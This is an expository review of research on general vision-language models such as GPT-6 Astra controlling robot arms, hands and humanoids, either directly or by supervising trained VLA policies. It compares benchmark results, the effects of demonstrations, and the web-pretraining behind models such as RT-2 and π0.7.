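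The household results come from RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm on a moving base. The Galbot team chose 15 tasks without looking at how the models performed, and ran every method from the same five starting positions in each task. This time GPT-6 Astra could also rewrite the VLA's instruction as a smaller goal, which it did in 66 of the 75 attempts.

| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Direct control | GPT-6 Astra supervising π0.5 |
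|---|---|---|---|
| Single skills π0.5 had trained on | 13 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Longer tasks π0.5 had trained on | 3 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Longer tasks new to π0.5 | 1 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| All tasks | 17 of 75 (22.7%) | 25 of 75 (33.3%) | 29 of 75 (38.7%) |

Supervision's overall lead over direct control could easily be due to chance. Supervision succeeded from 13 starting positions where direct control failed, and direct control succeeded from nine where supervision failed. The two set-ups also managed the model's context differently. Supervision's lead over π0.5 alone is better supported, at 18 to six on the same count.

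On longer tasks that π0.5 had not trained on, GPT-6 Astra did worse with the VLA's help than without it. For example, it sorted bottles for recycling in all five direct attempts but in only three of the supervised ones. The pattern was the same on RoboLab, a benchmark of mostly simple one-armed tasks for which the VLA had no training data. The VLA alone succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when GPT-6 Astra supervised it and 98 percent when GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly, although the rules allowed GPT-6 Astra repeat attempts. Poor proposals from the VLA can apparently lower performance because GPT-6 Astra uses its decisions to repair them.

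### When supervision helps

A short calculation shows how a supervisor can improve a weak policy and harm a strong one. Let p be the policy's success rate on its own, d the share of those successes that supervision loses, and r the share of the policy's failures that supervision rescues. The success rate under supervision is then

S = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r.

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and a supervisor rescues a fraction r of its failures but spoils a fraction d of its successes. Supervision then raises the success rate only if (1 − p)r > pd, or p < r/(r + d). It is therefore less likely to help a strong policy, because there are few failures to rescue and many successes that the supervisor could spoil.

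The Galbot team's kitchen tests provide estimates of both rates. When GPT-6 Astra supervised π0.5, it failed from six of the 17 starting positions where π0.5 had succeeded alone, so d is about 0.35. It succeeded from 18 of the other 58, so r is about 0.31. At those rates, supervision helps only policies that succeed less than about 47 percent of the time alone. That fits the tie on single skills, where π0.5 succeeded 52 percent of the time alone. The same rates would predict that supervision makes a policy as good as MolmoAct less successful. The estimate is rough, partly because a VLA can succeed once and fail the next time from the same position, so GPT-6 Astra may not have caused all six losses. It probably did cause harm in one task, where π0.5 alone set up a mug at the coffee machine in three of five attempts, but GPT-6 Astra failed all five with or without π0.5's help.

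Both rates depend on the harness. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) examined how much a less flexible harness reduces performance. EBench has 26 simulated household, shop and factory tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received notes and pictures from one demonstration of each task. The model could hand control to a trained policy for up to 300 simulation steps at a time, but could not change the policy's instruction or edit its movements.

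| Trained policy | Policy alone | Supervised by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 41.4% | 53.0% |
| InternW0-Δ, which also predicts how the scene will change | 49.2% | 56.0% |

Direct control reached 46.7 percent, so on average both pairs did better than either the general model or the trained policy alone. The better pair only roughly matched OpenWAM-α, the best trained policy in the comparison, which reached 55.3 percent without a general model.

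The pairs still did worse than if the better of the two parts had handled each task alone. Yao and colleagues trace this to three faults. GPT-6 Astra gave the policy most of the steps even on tasks where the policy rarely succeeded, much like the older models that followed MolmoAct indiscriminately. The policy always received the whole task as its instruction, so it could not work on just the next subgoal. When GPT-6 Astra took back control while the robot was holding an object, it often failed to maintain the grip and dropped the object. The first fault is a failure of judgement, the second comes from the harness, and better software could probably reduce the third.

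### Calling the policy only for contact

*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the trained policy for less of the task. Coding agents called the policy, a VLA, in short bursts to grasp an object, press a button or turn a tap. Ordinary geometric routines made the other arm movements, using depth measurements to locate the target. After each burst, the agent checked the result and could move the gripper to a better starting position and try again. In one run, the agent was moving the gripper to a basket to deliver a box of cream cheese when it noticed that the gripper was empty, so it went back and called the VLA again.

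On the standard LIBERO tasks, this system succeeded 96.0 percent of the time, about the same as its VLA alone at 95.3 percent. The gap was much larger on LIBERO-Pro, which changes the instruction or swaps the positions of objects. The VLA often repeated the movement it had learned for the original task and went to the old object or place. Its success rate fell to 50.0 percent, while the full system reached 82.4 percent with Claude Code as the agent. On RoboCasa365, with a different VLA and Codex as the agent, the system raised success from 30.0 to 57.2 percent. The Galbot team's 38.7 percent is not directly comparable with these results, because the team used other tasks and gave GPT-6 Astra no depth measurements.

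Much of the gain depended on practice. Before the test, the agent worked on one version of each task, resetting the scene until it found a sequence that worked, and saved that sequence with notes on what had gone wrong. Removing this memory for one group of LIBERO-Pro tasks lowered success only from 87 to 79 percent when the instruction had changed, still far above the VLA's 45 percent. When objects had moved, success fell from 87 to 31 percent, below the VLA's 42 percent. The general model seems to understand new instructions without practice, but it had to learn by trying where to position the arm so that the VLA's grasp would work.

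### Fingers and whole bodies

Robot hands with many joints make the general model more dependent on a policy. The Galbot team fine-tuned π0.5 to control a pair of simulated hands, using 100 demonstrations of each of ten tasks, then scored the three methods out of 100, with partial credit. Direct control averaged 16.6, π0.5 alone 44.2 and supervision 61.6. When supervising, GPT-6 Astra changed only 12 percent of the steps, mostly to deal with missed grasps, dropped objects and bad placements.

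A small correction by GPT-6 Astra helped in one successful trial of a separate test, in which two robot hands had to stack disks on a peg. π0.5 was about to release the smaller disk while it was still above the stack. GPT-6 Astra detected this, delayed the release and moved the hand down until the disk made contact. It then let π0.5 open the hand and withdraw. With written advice from earlier trials, the two models succeeded in five of ten trials. In other tests, GPT-6 Astra's checks failed. It once reported that an egg was upright when the egg was lying on its side.

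GPT-6 Astra had little success when it had to move the fingers itself. In a test of turning a cylinder continuously within one hand, a network trained for the task kept the cylinder close to its moving target 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra usually kept hold of the cylinder but barely turned it, because turning an object requires some fingers to let go and move while others hold on.

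On humanoid robots, trained whole-body controllers handled balance while GPT-6 Astra chose speeds, directions or positions for the hands. On HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra outscored the best published result from three reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks, though it received exact information about the simulated scene. On another benchmark, SIMPLE, it succeeded in 50 of 60 trials at tasks such as picking things up and passing a carton from one hand to the other. The official scoring for the carton task was lenient because it did not require a stable hold after the first hand let go. GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated closed fingers as proof of a secure grip when the table was still supporting the object's weight.

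A trained controller helps less if the general model still has to describe the whole movement. In the Galbot team's locomotion test, GPT-6 Astra had to write 1,625 numbers for every half-second of walking, including positions and speeds for all 29 joints, and a trained controller tried to follow them. The robot never finished the obstacle course in five attempts, even though GPT-6 Astra had notes from earlier attempts and, on the last, an example of walking. When a specialised network generated the same kind of numbers for the same controller, the robot finished in 13 seconds. GPT-6 Astra did much better when it only had to choose forward steps and turns from a camera image and software carried them out. In simulated buildings, it followed 46 of 50 detailed route descriptions and found 41 of 50 objects, although it often took long detours while searching.

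## Choosing each movement without a trained motor policy

Under direct control, the general model chooses where the gripper goes, how it turns and when it closes, and no trained policy can correct a poor choice. A 2023 test of GPT-4 gave the first good evidence that a language model could do this.

### GPT-4 writes out a path

Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2023), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators*, tested GPT-4 on 30 everyday tasks with a real robot arm, such as wiping a plate with a sponge. GPT-4 received no images. When it named an object, a separate vision system returned the object's position and size in three dimensions. GPT-4 then wrote code that produced a long list of gripper poses, each with a position and a rotation about the vertical axis. The arm moved through these poses in order, without using feedback to correct its motion along the way.

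In simulation, given exact object positions, GPT-4 succeeded 57.3 percent of the time. The original prompt from Code as Policies, with its ready-made movements and 77 examples, succeeded 22.0 percent of the time because it could do only simple pick-and-place tasks, though it did those almost perfectly.

GPT-4 had more information about shapes than it could express in numbers. When it had to draw a circle or a five-pointed star, it succeeded 60 percent of the time by writing code that computed the path, but only 10 percent of the time by listing the positions itself.

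Inaccurate gripper poses caused 48.3 percent of the failures, and bad plans caused 25.9 percent. For example, GPT-4's first attempt to pick up a bowl always failed because it reached for the middle, where there was nothing to grip. Tracking software then reported how the bowl had moved, and in one trial GPT-4 switched to the rim on its third attempt. Such corrections raised its success rate with the bowl from zero to 20 percent, but GPT-4 could only correct itself after a whole attempt had failed.

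### One turn of the loop

GPT-6 Astra can look at the scene after every movement. This loop of moving and looking is central to *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, in which Zhang and colleagues used a simulated robot with two arms.

Each turn starts with three colour images, one from the robot's head and one from each wrist. The model also receives seven numbers for each arm, which describe the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The harness adds the joint angles, which the model can read but not command, and the number of simulation steps left.

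The model replies with a single call that names only the values it wants to change. An invented example, slightly simplified, would be:

```
move_eef(right_x=0.31, right_y=-0.42, right_z=0.85, right_gripper=1)
```

This command sends the right gripper to a point measured in metres from a fixed origin and opens it fully. The model also writes a short note explaining the movement. The only other action the model can take is to give up.

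Fixed software checks the target, plans a path for the joints and moves the arm. If the target is out of reach, the arm stays still and the model receives an error message. Otherwise, the model receives new images on the next turn, along with the distance between the requested position and the actual one. If the gripper stopped at a height of 0.87 metres instead of 0.85, the harness would report a distance of 20 millimetres. This distance doesn't measure whether the target was a sensible choice, so the model has to look at the images to find out whether the gripper is above the plate.

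An attempt ends after 100 turns or when the simulation steps run out, and longer movements use more steps. The harness keeps all earlier text but only the images from the last two turns.

### Ahead of 40 trained policies

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts at RoboDojo's 42 tasks, or 22.48 percent. DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard that day, succeeded in 19.34 percent. Two other language models did far worse through the same interface. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88 percent of its attempts, and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92 percent of its 420. The fixed software therefore cannot account for GPT-6 Astra's result, and the difference probably comes from its training.

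GPT-6 Astra and the trained policies were good at very different tasks.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Best trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| Insert tubes | 0.0% | 59.3% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0.0% | 90.0% |

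The model's failures often came from its movements, even when it seemed to understand the task. It never completed the mahjong task in 50 attempts, though in one it picked out the tile that matched its opponent's play. In one attempt at the tower, it knocked over what it had already built while reaching for the next block.

GPT-6 Astra's overall lead depends on RoboDojo's "Open" category, where the instructions vary and the benchmark provides no demonstrations to train on. It succeeded in 31.0 percent of these attempts, compared with 2.1 percent for DM0.5. GPT-6 Astra also led on generalization tasks, with 30.5 percent to DM0.5's 11.0 percent. But it trailed on memory, long tasks and precision. On precision tasks, it succeeded 4.0 percent of the time, compared with 16.8 percent for DM0.5. Without the Open category, the average would be 20.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 23.7 percent for DM0.5.

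The comparison also favoured the language models because their prompts included a description of each task from the benchmark's wiki, with the conditions for full and partial credit. The prompts also gave general advice, such as using an idle arm's camera to get a better view. For a task that involved picking up a named object, the description specified a lift of at least 10 centimetres. The trained policies did not receive this text, and Zhang and colleagues did not rerun them with it. The descriptions may have helped GPT-6 Astra, but they were not enough on their own, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash received them too.

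GPT-6 Astra's lead over trained policies may also have been brief. *RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra's scores on 30 of the tasks with those of two newer trained policies. Simate-beta averaged 33.7 out of 100 and Liber-0 Preview 31.8, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 26.9 in the trials by Zhang and colleagues. The 30 tasks leave out the generalization category, which was one of GPT-6 Astra's strongest.

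### Mirrored images and reversed axes

Zhang and colleagues tested how GPT-6 Astra responded when its cameras or controls worked abnormally. They took eight scenes in which it had picked up an object, then changed the set-up without explaining the change to the model.

| Change | Successes in 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Images upside down | 8 |
| Images mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
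| Right wrist camera only | 3 |
| Each movement off by a random amount, 10 cm on average | 3 |
| All three position axes reversed | 4 |

With mirrored images, the model first prepared the wrong arm to pick up a pair of scissors, then noticed that the other arm was closer and switched. With random errors, the model read in the second turn that the gripper had missed its target by 129 millimetres, and it kept correcting the gripper's position until it had picked up the scissors.

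With the axes reversed, the model sent the gripper the wrong way. On the next turn it saw the edge of the table in the wrist camera and wrote that its "forward/back estimate was reversed". The correction it requested was out of reach, but it made further adjustments, lifted the scissors a few millimetres to check its grip and succeeded on the nineteenth call. The tool's description did contain a clue to the reversal, since it listed the permitted heights as negative numbers.

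These attempts are evidence against the prediction that a general model cannot correct itself from physical feedback, but they are too few to show how reliably it does so. Four successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 16 to 84 percent. The researchers also did not test trained policies under the same conditions, so a trained policy might have performed just as well.

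Larger tests show how much GPT-6 Astra gains from more chances to correct itself. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a test in which the model studied RoboDojo's training demonstrations and then had up to ten times the usual number of steps. Its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9 percent, and precision tasks improved most. This result isn't comparable with the trained policies' scores, because those policies had to finish within the normal limit. Extra steps also don't help after some mistakes. In one attempt, the model tipped over a cup, set it upright and continued pouring, but it couldn't recover the spilled liquid.

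### Judging depth and using touch

Zhou and colleagues looked for the causes of failure by changing what GPT-6 Astra could sense. They used four difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with altered scenes, and ran 40 attempts under each condition.

The model succeeded in 19 attempts with ordinary images. It succeeded in 24 when it also received the cameras' parameters, such as focal lengths and positions, and in 25 when it also had to estimate each object's depth before acting. An exact depth map raised the number to 27. With a tool that returned the exact position of any point it chose, the model succeeded in 24 attempts, the same number as with the camera parameters alone.

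The depth estimates were fairly good, with an average error between 1.9 and 3.8 centimetres in three example tasks. For the plate in the earlier example, which appeared 100 pixels to the side of the image's centre, a depth error of 3.8 centimetres would shift the sideways aim by only about 0.8 centimetres. The gripper would also stop 3.8 centimetres too near or too far along the camera's line of sight, unless a later image prompted a correction. These estimates are accurate enough for approaching a plate but not for inserting a plug. The prediction that a general model cannot produce usable distances therefore holds only for precise work.

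Even with an exact depth map, the model still failed a third of the time. The differences in results between the kinds of depth information are small enough to be due to chance, but they do suggest that GPT-6 Astra can read a depth map. Depth maps had been of little use to the earlier models that Berman and colleagues tested.

Touch made a larger difference. Zhou and colleagues used five tasks from UniVTAC, a simulated benchmark for robots with touch sensors in their grippers, and ran 100 attempts under each condition.

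| What GPT-6 Astra received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14% |
| Touch readings | 16% |
| Camera images and touch readings shown as pictures | 30% |
| Camera images and forces written as numbers | 50% |
| Camera images and touch readings in both forms | 48% |

The model did better with numbers than with pictures from a touch sensor, possibly because those pictures look nothing like photographs. While inserting an HDMI plug, it treated a rise in vertical force as a sign that the plug was blocked, adjusted the plug, and resumed pushing once the force fell.

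These results support Brooks's view that touch matters a great deal for delicate work. They weaken the further claim that a model has to learn touch from recorded touch data, because GPT-6 Astra could reason about forces it received as text. But half the attempts still failed, and someone had to fit sensors and convert their readings to text before the model could use them.

### Turning while moving

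Zhou and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra on five full benchmarks. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two arms, it succeeded in 76.0 percent of 500 attempts, while the best trained policy in the comparison, OpenWAM-α, reached 66.8 percent. The model's prompt included demonstrations as well as camera parameters, so this was not a zero-shot test. On RoboCasa GR1, which uses a humanoid with multi-fingered hands, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.0 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for OpenWAM-α.

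The researchers then designed a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, in which the goal is easy to understand but the movement is hard. Its 36 scenes use familiar objects. In one, the robot has to carry a long bar through a narrow opening. In others, it has to stand a book in a slot or store mugs with their handles facing a given direction. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only four of the 36 scenes (11.1 percent).

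The bar shows why these tasks are difficult. If the bar has length L and thickness t, and it is turned by an angle θ from the direction of travel, it needs an opening wider than

L sin θ + t cos θ.

A bar 30 centimetres long and 2 centimetres thick would fit through a 10-centimetre opening only if the robot kept it within about 15 degrees of straight all the way through, not just at the end. In one failed attempt, GPT-6 Astra picked up the bar without trouble but got stuck near the opening.

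The same weakness appeared on a real two-armed robot. Without demonstrations, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 10 of 25 attempts (40 percent) across five tasks. It put a block in a bowl all five times but never picked up a mango with a peach beside it. The gripper could not open wide enough to grasp the mango lengthwise, so it had to turn and grasp it across its shorter side. It also had to approach at an angle to avoid the peach. Zhang and colleagues have no comparable success rate on real robots because they stopped their trials after the model's movements damaged equipment.

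### Why demonstrations help in some tests

Results are sharply divided on whether showing a model how to do a task corrects bad movements. The demonstration can go into the prompt without changing the model's weights, an approach called in-context learning.

| Test | What the model received | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 34 RoboDojo tasks | One example as images and gripper poses | 22.9% | 17.9% |
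| Same 34 tasks | One example described in text | 22.9% | 12.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 5 LIBERO-Plus tasks | Images, written steps and recorded actions | 64% | 86% |
| LIBERO-GeoMotion, 36 scenes | Demonstrations | 11.1% | 50% |
| Real robot, 5 tasks | One example of a similar task | 40% | 80% |
| Liu and colleagues, 10 RoboDojo tasks | One example for most tasks, as images and recorded actions | 45.6 points | 60.6 points |
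| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, RoboDojo | Notes and code the model had prepared from training demonstrations | 15.6% | 29.7% |

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest controlled test, with 340 pairs of attempts at the same tasks in the same scenes. Each example came from a different arrangement of the objects. The images turned 31 failures into successes but 48 successes into failures. If the images made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 percent of the time, so it is uncertain whether they did harm. The text turned 18 failures into successes but 52 successes into failures, a split that would almost never occur by chance.

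The examples rarely helped with tasks the model could not already do. On 15 tasks it had never solved in these scenes, it succeeded in two of 150 attempts with images and in none with text. On the other 19, its success rate fell from 41.1 percent to 31.1 percent with images and 23.2 percent with text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have copied positions that suited only the demonstrated scene, or that it already understood these tasks and lacked only precision. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

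A change of scene alone cannot explain why Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, because their LIBERO-Plus demonstrations also came from altered scenes. In their tests, which had 50 attempts per condition, the form of the demonstration mattered. Showing only the first and last images lowered success from 64 to 46 percent, while a series of images made no difference. Written steps raised it to 78 percent, and images combined with recorded actions raised it to 82 percent. But Zhang and colleagues' images also came with gripper poses, so the form of the demonstration explains only part of the difference between the two results.

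The two teams' harnesses also differed. Zhang and colleagues' model had to give each target as a fixed position in the room, so a position copied from the example would be wrong once the objects had moved. Zhou and colleagues' model specified displacements from the gripper's current position, which may be easier to adapt. It could also retrieve any earlier observation, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model lost its images after two turns. Neither team tested whether these differences explain the results.

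*Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) suggests that demonstrations are most useful for turning the gripper, because material from the web may show rotations less explicitly than simple movements. Several of Zhou and colleagues' results fit this. On the real robot, one demonstration raised the model's success with the mango from none to three of five attempts, and its success at emptying a cup into a drawer from two to all five. The model more often tilted the cup after seeing the demonstration, whereas without it the model sometimes kept trying to reach in and pick out the objects.

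Liu and colleagues' results are especially useful because they used the same benchmark as Zhang and colleagues. Their average score rose by 15 points with a demonstration, but two of the ten tasks account for the whole gain. Building a tower rose from 16 to 100 and folding clothes from 4 to 84, while the average across the other eight tasks fell slightly. The gain in folding clothes may be due more to the harness than to the demonstration, since the same model had scored 76.4 without one in Zhang and colleagues' trials. The tower is stronger evidence that demonstrations help. Across 50 arrangements of the blocks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.6 with one demonstration in Liu and colleagues' harness, compared with 16.4 without any in Zhang and colleagues'.

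Liu and colleagues also found signs that the model copies demonstrations too closely. After three demonstrations of folding a towel, a real robot scored 100 with the same towel and 90 with an unfamiliar one, but only 40 with a larger one. The model still planned a diagonal fold, but it did not adjust its movements enough for the larger size.

A small pilot found almost no benefit from demonstrations, but *VICTR* (Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had found that they helped a robot-specific policy, made by retraining π0.5 to use them. During a task, the system estimates how far the robot has progressed and gives the policy an example from the same stage. On eight tasks outside its training data, the policy succeeded 23.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent for a version of π0.5 retrained without this method.

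They then let GPT-6 Astra control the same two-armed robot on the easiest and hardest tasks in their full set. It put a square on a peg in one of five attempts with ten demonstrations and in one of five without any. It never finished sorting objects into containers. Macesanu and colleagues conclude that robot-specific policies are still better at carrying out movements. That is plausible, but the pilot is weak evidence for it, because the policy's 23.8 percent is an average over eight tasks and GPT-6 Astra attempted only two. With five attempts per condition, the pilot could also have missed a benefit from demonstrations.

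Macesanu and colleagues suspect that demonstrations mainly help π0.5 work out what an unfamiliar task requires, which GPT-6 Astra can already do from the instruction and the images. They think GPT-6 Astra might learn more from its own attempts, with feedback on which ones worked. Liu and colleagues have some evidence that a model's own experience matters, at least within a single attempt. On four tasks, they gave GPT-6 Astra room for 24 short records, each showing the scene before and after some movements. It averaged 80.3 points when 12 records came from a demonstration and 12 from its own actions so far, but 60.8 when 22 came from the demonstration.

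## Retraining a language model on robot data

Developers can turn a language model into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by retraining it on recorded robot movements, instead of putting a demonstration in the prompt. VLAs allow a controlled test of what general models contribute to robotics. Researchers can train the same network on the same robot data twice, starting once from web-trained weights and once from random weights, and compare the results.

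### Movements as tokens

Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, added a stop signal to the usual seven numbers for an arm's movement and wrote all eight as whole numbers. Apart from the stop signal, the researchers divided the range of each quantity into 256 equal steps, so a value x becomes roughly

k = round(255 · (x − x_min) / (x_max − x_min)).

Suppose the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres either way along an axis in one action. The number 128 then means almost no movement, and 91 means about 2.9 centimetres in the negative direction.

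Each number also needs a token. Brohan and colleagues retrained two vision-language models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1000, but PaLM-E did not, so they reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to represent the numbers.

Each training example contains a camera image and a question, such as "What action should the robot take to pick up the can?" The answer is the string of numbers from a demonstration. The model learns to predict this string one token at a time, just as it learned to predict text. When the model controls a robot, software restricts its output to action tokens.

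This method needs no new parts, but it is slow. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion weights, produced only one to three actions a second. Many newer VLAs attach a smaller network, called an action expert, that produces a stretch of movement at once. In π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, the vision-language model is Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, and the action expert has 860 million. The action expert takes the larger network's internal activity as input and outputs 50 steps, or one second of movement on most of the robots used (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new set.

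The action expert learns by a method called flow matching. Let A be the 50 correct steps and ε a set of random numbers of the same size. Training mixes them in a random proportion t between 0 and 1,

A_t = tA + (1 − t)ε,

and teaches the network to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the correct movement. To control the robot, the network starts from noise and moves towards a usable action in five steps. This helps when a task has several good solutions. If some demonstrations pass a glass on the left and others pass it on the right, a network that learned their average would hit the glass, whereas flow matching can produce either path.

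### RT-2 with and without the web

RT-2's robot data came from 13 robots that Google ran for 17 months in an office kitchen. Brohan and colleagues tested three ways of using this data: training a network from scratch, fine-tuning a web-trained model on the robot data alone, and "co-fine-tuning" that model on the robot data mixed with its original web data. Most of the test tasks involved picking things up and placing them, and the tests used objects, backgrounds and rooms that were not in the robot data.

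| Training of RT-2 (PaLI-X version) | 5 billion weights | 55 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, from scratch | 9% | Not tested |
| Web training, then robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Web training, then robot and web data together | 44% | 63% |

Starting from a web-trained model made the largest difference, though probably less than the 9 percent figure suggests. A network that starts with 5 billion random weights may be too large to train on this amount of robot data. RT-1, an earlier policy with only 35 million weights and no vision-language model behind it, was trained on the same robot data and succeeded 32 percent of the time in similar tests, still only about half the rate of the largest RT-2. The benefit of mixing in web data is clear only for the larger model. In the smaller one, it raised success with the easier unseen objects from 24 to 60 percent but lowered success with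 the harder backgrounds from 50 to 29 percent.

On tasks like those in the robot data, web training made no visible difference. RT-1 succeeded 92 percent of the time, and the two main versions of RT-2 succeeded 91 and 93 percent. Web training therefore seems to have helped the robot use its skills in unfamiliar situations, without making it better at the skills themselves.

The advantage was greatest when the instruction required knowledge that the robot data lacked. Brohan and colleagues asked the robot to move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, or a banana near the sum of two plus one. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded in 60 percent of these tests and the PaLM-E version in 40 percent, compared with 17 percent for RT-1. This is good evidence against the prediction that a model cannot connect words to the objects in front of it, although RT-2 had robot training that a general model lacks.

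RT-2's movements were much more limited. It did poorly at wiping, folding a towel, and grasping objects by the handle. In a separate test of pushing objects, a version of RT-2 went to the correct pen but pushed it off the table because the pen rolled, unlike the blocks in its training data. Brohan and colleagues conclude that web training helped the robot use its existing motions in new ways but didn't teach it new ones. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics. The comparison with GPT-3's versatility fits RT-2's understanding of instructions better than its movements.

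### Which part of the web training helped

Starting from random weights removes everything the model learned about both images and language, so the main RT-2 test cannot separate their effects. Brohan and colleagues also tested policies that used the pretrained image networks VC-1 and R3M. These averaged only 10 and 12 percent on the unseen tests, well below RT-1, so pretraining on images was evidently not enough in this set-up.

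Another policy, MOO, used a vision-language model only to mark the named object in the camera image. It succeeded 58 percent of the time with the easier unseen objects, compared with 31 percent for RT-1, but it did worse than RT-1 in unfamiliar rooms. Help with finding the object therefore accounts for part of RT-2's advantage, but RT-2 also performed better in new surroundings. These policies differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

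"Web training" also describes PaLM-E's training only loosely. Before becoming RT-2, the model had trained on robot images paired with questions about planning, and some of those images may have resembled the test scenes. But the images did not come with movements, and the version of RT-2 built on PaLI-X averaged the same 62 percent on the main unseen tests, so the images probably do not explain the result.

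PaLM-E had already provided evidence that training on one kind of task can help with another. *PaLM-E* (2023) reports that, in three areas of robotics, a model trained on a mixture of robot tasks and general images and text did significantly better than one trained only on data from that area. The better model also started from pretrained language and vision networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixed training data. PaLM-E's output was text, and *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) describes it as a high-level policy. The transfer therefore helped with deciding what the robot should do, while other software or networks produced the movements.

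### Newer tests of the starting point

More recent experiments confirm that a web-trained model is a much better starting point than random weights. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies for three simulated benchmarks, starting either from random weights or from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B. To produce the actions, they tried both a small output network and a larger action expert like the one in Physical Intelligence's models.

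| Benchmark | Small output network, from scratch | Small output network, from Qwen3-VL | Action expert, from scratch | Action expert, from Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-10: long tabletop tasks | 66.6% | 92.4% | 68.6% | 91.8% |
| SimplerBridge: simulated copies of real robot tasks | 19.4% | 45.8% | 28.9% | 50.5% |
| RoboCasa GR1: household tasks for a humanoid | 20.3% | 49.5% | 30.1% | 51.7% |

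Without web training, the policies kept nearly three-quarters of their success rate on Libero-10, which has the simplest movements and least varied scenes. On the other benchmarks, they kept 41 to 58 percent. This fits the RT-2 result that web training matters less when a task closely resembles the robot data.

*VLM4VLA* (2026) reports even larger losses on SimplerBridge. Three policies succeeded 47 to 55 percent of the time when they started from web-trained weights, but only 14 to 18 percent of the time when trained from scratch. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also found random weights substantially worse on every benchmark it used. All these experiments used the same training procedure for both starting points, which isolates the effect of the starting weights but gives networks with random weights no extra training to catch up. They show that web training improves the results of a given amount of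 robot training, but not how much more robot data could make up the difference.

A model that is better at ordinary vision-language tasks does not always make a better robot policy. Lin and colleagues cite this as a finding of *VLM4VLA*, but *StarVLA-α* reports that newer, stronger Qwen models did improve robot control. Both could be right, since better vision-language performance may predict better robot control within one family of models but not across unrelated models.

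Extra training on questions about the physical world helps surprisingly little. Before the robot training, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on one of seven kinds of question, such as how far apart two objects are, where the camera is, or what the gripper is holding. On Libero-10, every kind raised success, by up to four points. On SimplerBridge, nearly every kind lowered it, and planning questions lowered it by eight points with the small output network. The best combination, pointing to objects and describing the scene from the robot's viewpoint, raised success on RoboCasa by only about two points. A model that can answer questions about distance evidently can't always use distance in its movements.

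### What robot training can erase

Robot training can also damage what the model learned earlier. Brohan and colleagues think mixing in web data helped RT-2 because the model kept training on familiar images and text. Lin and colleagues found further signs of damage when they trained Qwen3-VL on questions about the physical world before training it on robot data. Changing all its weights in that first step gave a worse starting point for robot training than LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The damage from changing all the weights was greater in weaker models.

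In May 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced a way to limit the damage, and π0.7 uses it. The vision-language model learns to predict movements as tokens, while the action expert learns from the vision-language model's internal activity. The action expert's errors do not change the vision-language model's weights, so an untrained action expert cannot disrupt what that model already represents.

These results are indirect evidence of forgetting, because they measure how well the robot does its job, not how well the model still handles language. Another sign of forgetting is that VLAs often ignore changed instructions, as in the LIBERO-Pro tests. Ai and colleagues tested this by telling a robot to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of what its training data showed. π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models, so robot training doesn't have to make a model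 ignore instructions.

### New homes and an air fryer

With RT-2, "unseen" could mean a new object on a familiar kind of counter. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, was meant to make a robot work in homes it had never entered. Its training data included about 400 hours from mobile robots in real homes, as well as data from other robots, web data and people's spoken instructions. *π0.5* (2025) describes tests in mock homes and three real homes, none of which appeared in the training data, though the chores and the kind of robot may also have been in that data.

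Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on appliances and tasks for which they had not deliberately collected robot data. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot completed part of the task after several false starts.

A person then coached π0.7 through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". This worked much better. The person supplied the plan, and π0.7 only had to carry out the movements. The company's older models did very badly with similar coaching, so good instructions also needed a policy that could follow them.

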